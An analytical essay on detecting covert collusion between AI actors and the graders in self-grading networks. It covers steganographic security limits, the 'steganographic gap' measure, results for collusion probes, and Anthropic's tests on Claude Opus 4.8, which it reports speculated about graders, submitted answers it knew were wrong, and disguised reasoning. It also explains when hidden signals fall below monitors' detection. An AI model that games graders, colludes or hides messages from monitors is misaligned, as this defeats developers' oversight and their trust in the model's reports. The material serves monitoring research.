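The classic illustration of steganography has two prisoners planning an escape by letter while a warden reads everything they write. Christian Cachin's model treats the warden's task as a statistical one. In it, according to Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, a hidden channel is secure to the extent that signal-bearing text is statistically close to ordinary text. If $P_C(t)$ is the probability of text $t$ in ordinary writing and $P_S(t)$ its probability in signal-bearing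 writing, the distance between them is

$$D(P_C\,\|\,P_S) = \sum_t P_C(t)\,\log_2\frac{P_C(t)}{P_S(t)}.$$

A distance of zero means that every text is equally likely in ordinary and signal-bearing writing. Any test that flags 1 per cent of ordinary texts will then flag 1 per cent of signal-bearing ones, however much text it examines.

When the distance is above zero, more text makes the signal easier to detect. Suppose a harmless phrase appears in 10 per cent of ordinary answers and 30 per cent of signal-bearing ones, and nothing else differs. The distance is then about 0.17 bits per answer. Flagging every answer with the phrase catches 30 per cent of signal-bearing answers and wrongly flags 10 per cent of ordinary ones. This is a poor test of a single answer, but the distance adds up over independent answers. If an auditor reads 100 answers from each network and flags the network when at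 least 20 contain the phrase, the test catches 99 per cent of signalling networks and wrongly flags 0.2 per cent of the others.

The auditor has to know which phrase to count. An auditor who instead checked 10,000 phrases, with a false-positive rate of 0.2 per cent for each, would expect about 20 false alarms from an honest network.

Ghanem argues that messages can stay statistically closer to ordinary ones when each hides less information, and that below some rate a monitor without access to the model does no better than chance. Experiments have not yet established that limit for AI agents. A signal for the grader to pass an action carries very little information, so it could fall below the limit.

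Perfect security depends on three strong assumptions: the sender reproduces the ordinary distribution exactly, the sender and receiver share a secret that the observer lacks, and the observer judges the text alone. A self-grading network would probably not meet these assumptions. Reward makes a useful feature more common and does nothing to keep the overall distribution unchanged. The shared secret would be in the weights, which the developer also has. The developer can also run the grader on any text and see how it responds.

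The distance can be zero without any careful concealment. If the grader learns to favour a style that its network already had, the actor's text need not change, in which case comparing the actor's writing before and after training would show no difference.

Conversely, a distance above zero does not prove that there is a signal. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, point out that collecting a reference set of innocent model reasoning is circular, since someone must already know which reasoning is innocent. An earlier version of the same actor is also an imperfect reference. Training is supposed to change how the actor works, so its text will differ even if it only learns to program better.

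### Comparing what two readers gain

Anwar and colleagues measure what a text enables its readers to do, so they don't need a reference set. A hidden message should help the intended reader more than an equally capable outsider who doesn't know the code.

Choose a task with input $X$ and correct answer $Y$, and a rule for scoring responses. Let $U(Y \mid X)$ be the best average score a reader can achieve without the suspicious text $Z$, and $U(Y \mid X, Z)$ the best it can achieve with it. The usefulness of the text to that reader is

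$$I = U(Y \mid X, Z) - U(Y \mid X).$$

With $I_{\text{rec}}$ for the intended reader, or receiver, and $I_{\text{sen}}$ for the outsider, or sentinel, the steganographic gap and its normalised version are

$$\Delta = I_{\text{rec}} - I_{\text{sen}}, \qquad \widetilde{\Delta} = 1 - \frac{I_{\text{sen}}}{I_{\text{rec}}}.$$

If a text raises the receiver's accuracy by 52 percentage points and the sentinel's by 37, the gap is 15 points. The normalised gap is $1 - 0.37/0.52 = 0.29$, which means that about 29 per cent of the text's value to the receiver is unavailable to the sentinel.

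Those figures come from one experiment, which used the coin-tracking task described earlier. Anwar and colleagues trained one model to reason in plain words, one to use a small set of codewords and one to use a larger set. When the model with the larger set was the receiver, the normalised gap was 0.92 against the plain model and 0.29 against the model with the small set, which shared some of its codewords. The gap was close to zero between identical models.

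In another experiment, the researchers scrambled a growing share of the words in the reasoning before showing it to the sentinel. With the same model in both roles, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 to 1. A weaker sentinel produced negative gaps when little of the text was scrambled, because it benefited more from reading another model's reasoning. The two readers therefore need similar abilities.

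They also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher. The gap grew with more training but was smaller for sentinels based on GPT-4.1 than for those based on GPT-5. It may have been smaller because models from the same family can partly read each other's encoded text.

The most useful case for self-grading involved an implicit message that anyone could read. A model summarising loan applications learned to use a negative tone for English applicants and a positive one for Welsh applicants, without stating their nationality. The decisions in its training data depended on nationality. The model and an untrained outsider both predicted the decision from the summary with 88 per cent accuracy, so there was no gap in the model's favour. Similarly, a persuasive error that misleads every grader should produce little or no gap, whereas a private code between actor and grader should produce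 a large one.

To apply the measure to self-grading, the developer treats the grader as the receiver and an outside grader as the sentinel. Judging whether a patch works would be the wrong task to use, because a signal to pass the patch makes the grader less accurate at it. $I_{\text{rec}}$ would then be negative, and the normalised gap would be meaningless.

A better score is the reward that the network stands to gain. In the earlier example of uneven audits, passing every answer with a certain phrase earned 1.4 on average once the phrase was common in the network's own work. Let $X$ be a reworded version of each answer and $Z$ the original wording. With only the reworded answers, the grader can't tell the authors apart, so it does best to reject everything and earns nothing. With the original wording, it earns the 1.4. If an outside grader scored in the same way gains 0.35 from the original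 wording, the normalised gap is

$$1 - \frac{0.35}{1.4} = 0.75.$$

So three quarters of the wording's value is available only to the network's own grader. As in the tests on grades, comparing that grader with a copy from before training would help show whether training created the advantage.

Anwar and colleagues say that to use the measure, a tester must be able to replay the text to different readers, observe their responses without real-world harm, and see the effect within the test. Grading a stored patch meets all three conditions. But they had trained or inserted every code in their experiments, and they knew which task would reveal it. A developer looking for an unknown signal has to guess which task it serves.

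### Detectors for planted collusion

Other researchers have trained detectors to recognise collusion between several agents. Some detectors analyse the transcript, while others use probes, which are small classifiers that analyse a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing text).

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on committees of four agents, two of which had secret instructions to steer the vote, and then applied the probes to new settings. One was a card game in which an agent signalled to its partner through ordinary table talk, using a code the two had agreed on in private. Language models reading these transcripts could not separate colluding games from honest ones without examples of such codes. With a few examples, Claude Sonnet caught 11 of 20 colluding games.

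*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) used a larger benchmark of committee votes and code reviews. Its main results come from 1,000 attempts at collusion and 1,900 honest discussions, scored before the vote so that the outcome could not reveal which were which.

| Study and detector | What it reads | How the collusion was planted | Collusion detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
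| Rose and colleagues, best probe method, card game | Activations | Instructions | 100% | 1% |
| Rose and colleagues, best probe method, six other settings | Activations | Instructions | 38% | 1% |
| Mohsin and Rahman, strongest probe | Activations | Instructions | 86% | 1% |
| Mohsin and Rahman, probe trained on agents' own choices | Activations | Instructions | 45% | 1% |
| Mohsin and Rahman, best language-model judge | Transcript | Instructions | 25% | 1% |
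| Mohsin and Rahman, word-based classifier | Transcript | Instructions | 20% | 1% |
| Mohsin and Rahman, strongest probe | Activations | Fine-tuning | 100% | 21–28% |
| Mohsin and Rahman, probe trained on agents' own choices | Activations | Fine-tuning | 14% | 0% |

The perfect result in the card game is uncertain because there were only 20 honest games. One false alarm would have meant a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. Even with none, the true rate could be as high as about 14 per cent.

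A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent is also too high if collusion is rare. If it affects one in every 1,000 graded answers, 100,000 answers would include 100 cases. A detector with an 86 per cent detection rate would catch 86 of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 8 per cent of its alarms would be real.

Mohsin and Rahman also question what the probes detect. In earlier tests, every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. They added agents that received the same instruction plus a note saying they had decided to refuse. A probe trained with the published method could not distinguish these agents from colluders. Its AUROC was 0.46, and random guessing gives 0.5.

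Their own strongest probe separated the two groups perfectly at first. When they removed the instruction and the private messages from the model's input, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.61. The drop may be partly due to the unfamiliar input, but the probe had also flagged 59 per cent of the discussions in which the instructed agents never acted on the instruction.

Nobody would instruct a self-grading network to collude, so the fine-tuning experiment is a closer match. Mohsin and Rahman trained a model on the replies of colluding agents, with the instructions removed, and then gave it only honest instructions. The strongest probe ranked the resulting colluders above honest agents almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.995. But the alarm threshold set on instructed agents no longer worked, as the false-alarm rates in the table show. The probe may also have been detecting a trace of the training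 replies rather than a goal.

The evidence is weakest for collusion that nobody planted. Both teams tried their probes on the game in which agents approve each other's work without seeing the required log. The best of Rose and colleagues' five methods reached an AUROC of 0.73, and three scored close to chance. Mohsin and Rahman's probe scored 0.50, while a simple classifier based on the words in the messages scored 0.89.

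Mohsin and Rahman say that these agents discussed the collusion openly, but when Rose and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 look for stated collusive reasoning in the agents' justifications and reflections, it found some in only 2 of 229 colluding episodes. Both may be right, because agents that have lowered their standard of evidence will talk about accepting a summary without describing it as collusion, and a classifier can learn to recognise that talk.

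A network that passes its own bad work because the style is familiar has no secret plan, so a probe trained to find secret plans may not detect the problem.

### Encoded content in Claude's reasoning

Anwar and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that Anthropic was the only leading AI company that had publicly reported testing for encoded reasoning. Anthropic had included such a test in a system card earlier that year, and ran one again for Claude Opus 4.8 in May.

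Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning contains useful information that a paraphrase would remove. It took about 9,000 maths transcripts from an earlier snapshot of Opus 4.8 and had another Claude model paraphrase the reasoning. It then trained one copy of the base model, the version that precedes later training, on the original reasoning and another copy on the paraphrases. The two copies performed very similarly on a maths benchmark. Anthropic concludes that most of the information the model uses when reasoning about maths is probably understandable to people.

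Anwar and colleagues object that either result would be hard to interpret. Some codes can survive paraphrasing, and the base model might not learn to use a code from a limited number of examples. In both cases the test would find no difference even though the original reasoning was encoded. A difference could also be misleading, because paraphrasing may remove legitimate reasoning steps.

The test is also limited for self-grading because it checks for hidden content that helps a model solve problems, but a passing signal only helps a solution get a higher grade. A model could use such a signal constantly without affecting the test result.

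Because of technical errors, Anthropic supervised Opus 4.8's reasoning in about 0.1 per cent of training episodes. The coin-tracking experiments showed that such supervision can teach a model to disguise its reasoning, so Anthropic tested how well Opus 4.8 could control its reasoning on request, for example by avoiding a particular word. It succeeded less often than most recent Claude models, which is mildly reassuring.

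### Speculation about graders

Anthropic's main concern about the training of Opus 4.8 was that the model increasingly reasoned about how its work would be graded. Anthropic used an automated review to examine several hundred thousand training transcripts and found that in roughly 0.1 per cent of episodes, the model speculated about satisfying a grader in ways that departed from the task. Sometimes it chose an answer by guessing what a hidden test would catch, or submitted an answer that its own reasoning had shown to be wrong.

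In some cases the model had not been told that a grader existed. When a user asked an early version to schedule a social-media post, it listed what "the grader probably checks", such as a discount code and the absence of hashtags. In another task, the model had to schedule a lesson for a date that had already passed. Instead of asking the user about the date, it considered whether the grader's clock might be set to an earlier time.

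Anthropic says such reasoning suggests the model was prioritising looking successful over actually succeeding. Anthropic saw no clear cases of this in the final model, which also made fewer misleading claims about its work than earlier models. But the assessment included no test specifically for behaviour aimed at gaming training. Claude Mythos Preview pointed out this gap when Anthropic asked it to review the assessment, and Anthropic agreed that better measurements would be desirable.

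Written reasoning may not reveal everything, as *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* also argues. Anthropic therefore looked for thoughts about graders in the model's activations. It sampled tens of thousands of training episodes and recorded the activations at fifty random points in each. The natural language autoencoder described earlier turned the activations at each point into a short English description. A Claude-based classifier then judged whether the description was about a grader.

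In around 5 per cent of the episodes, the activations indicated awareness of a grader, although the prompt had not mentioned grading and the model never wrote about it. A second classifier judged that the model was adapting its behaviour to exploit the grader in 0.5 per cent of all sampled episodes. These include episodes whose prompts did mention grading, and Anthropic considers many of those cases fairly harmless.

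The 0.5 per cent is the better figure to compare with the 0.1 per cent from the transcripts, since both concern attempts to satisfy a grader at the expense of the task. The 5 per cent covers any thought about a grader.

Anthropic calls these results preliminary and does not trust the method to give precise rates. The true rate could be higher, because the method examines only a small part of each episode. It could also be lower, because the classifier can make mistakes. If one positive description is enough to count an episode, and each episode has 50 descriptions, a classifier that wrongly flags one description in 1,000 would wrongly flag $1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 5$ per cent of episodes. Anthropic has some evidence from other early experiments that the awareness is real. The figure is also an average over training and may not describe the released model.

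Some forms of collusion, such as deliberately tailoring work to a grader or planning a signal for it, require the actor to have some idea that the grader exists. But shared errors, familiar style and habits that reward has reinforced can all produce a false pass without the actor considering who will judge its work. The absence of thoughts about graders would therefore not rule out collusion.

Thoughts about the grader would not show collusion either. An honest actor also has reasons to think about how others will assess its work, just as a student might check the marking scheme before an exam. In one of Anthropic's examples, the model had two correct ways to define a filter in a web analytics tool and, with the grader in mind, chose the more readable one, which did no harm. Many of the graders the model was thinking about may also have been programs such as hidden tests, which a model can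 fool but which cannot learn to cooperate with it.

Evidence of collusion would have to cover the grader as well as the actor. A developer might look for it with a method Anthropic used in another investigation. Anthropic gave an AI investigator access to the activations behind transcripts that other checks had flagged as concerning, and asked it to find conflicts between the model's internal state and its stated reasoning. In one case, the model described an image that nobody had attached, while an internal feature associated with missing attachments was active.

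A developer could search in the same way through cases where a grader passed broken patches from its own network. If the activations indicated that the grader had noticed the fault, shared error would be an unlikely explanation. If they indicated that it had recognised the author, the developer would next check whether it also recognises the author when it correctly rejects the network's work.
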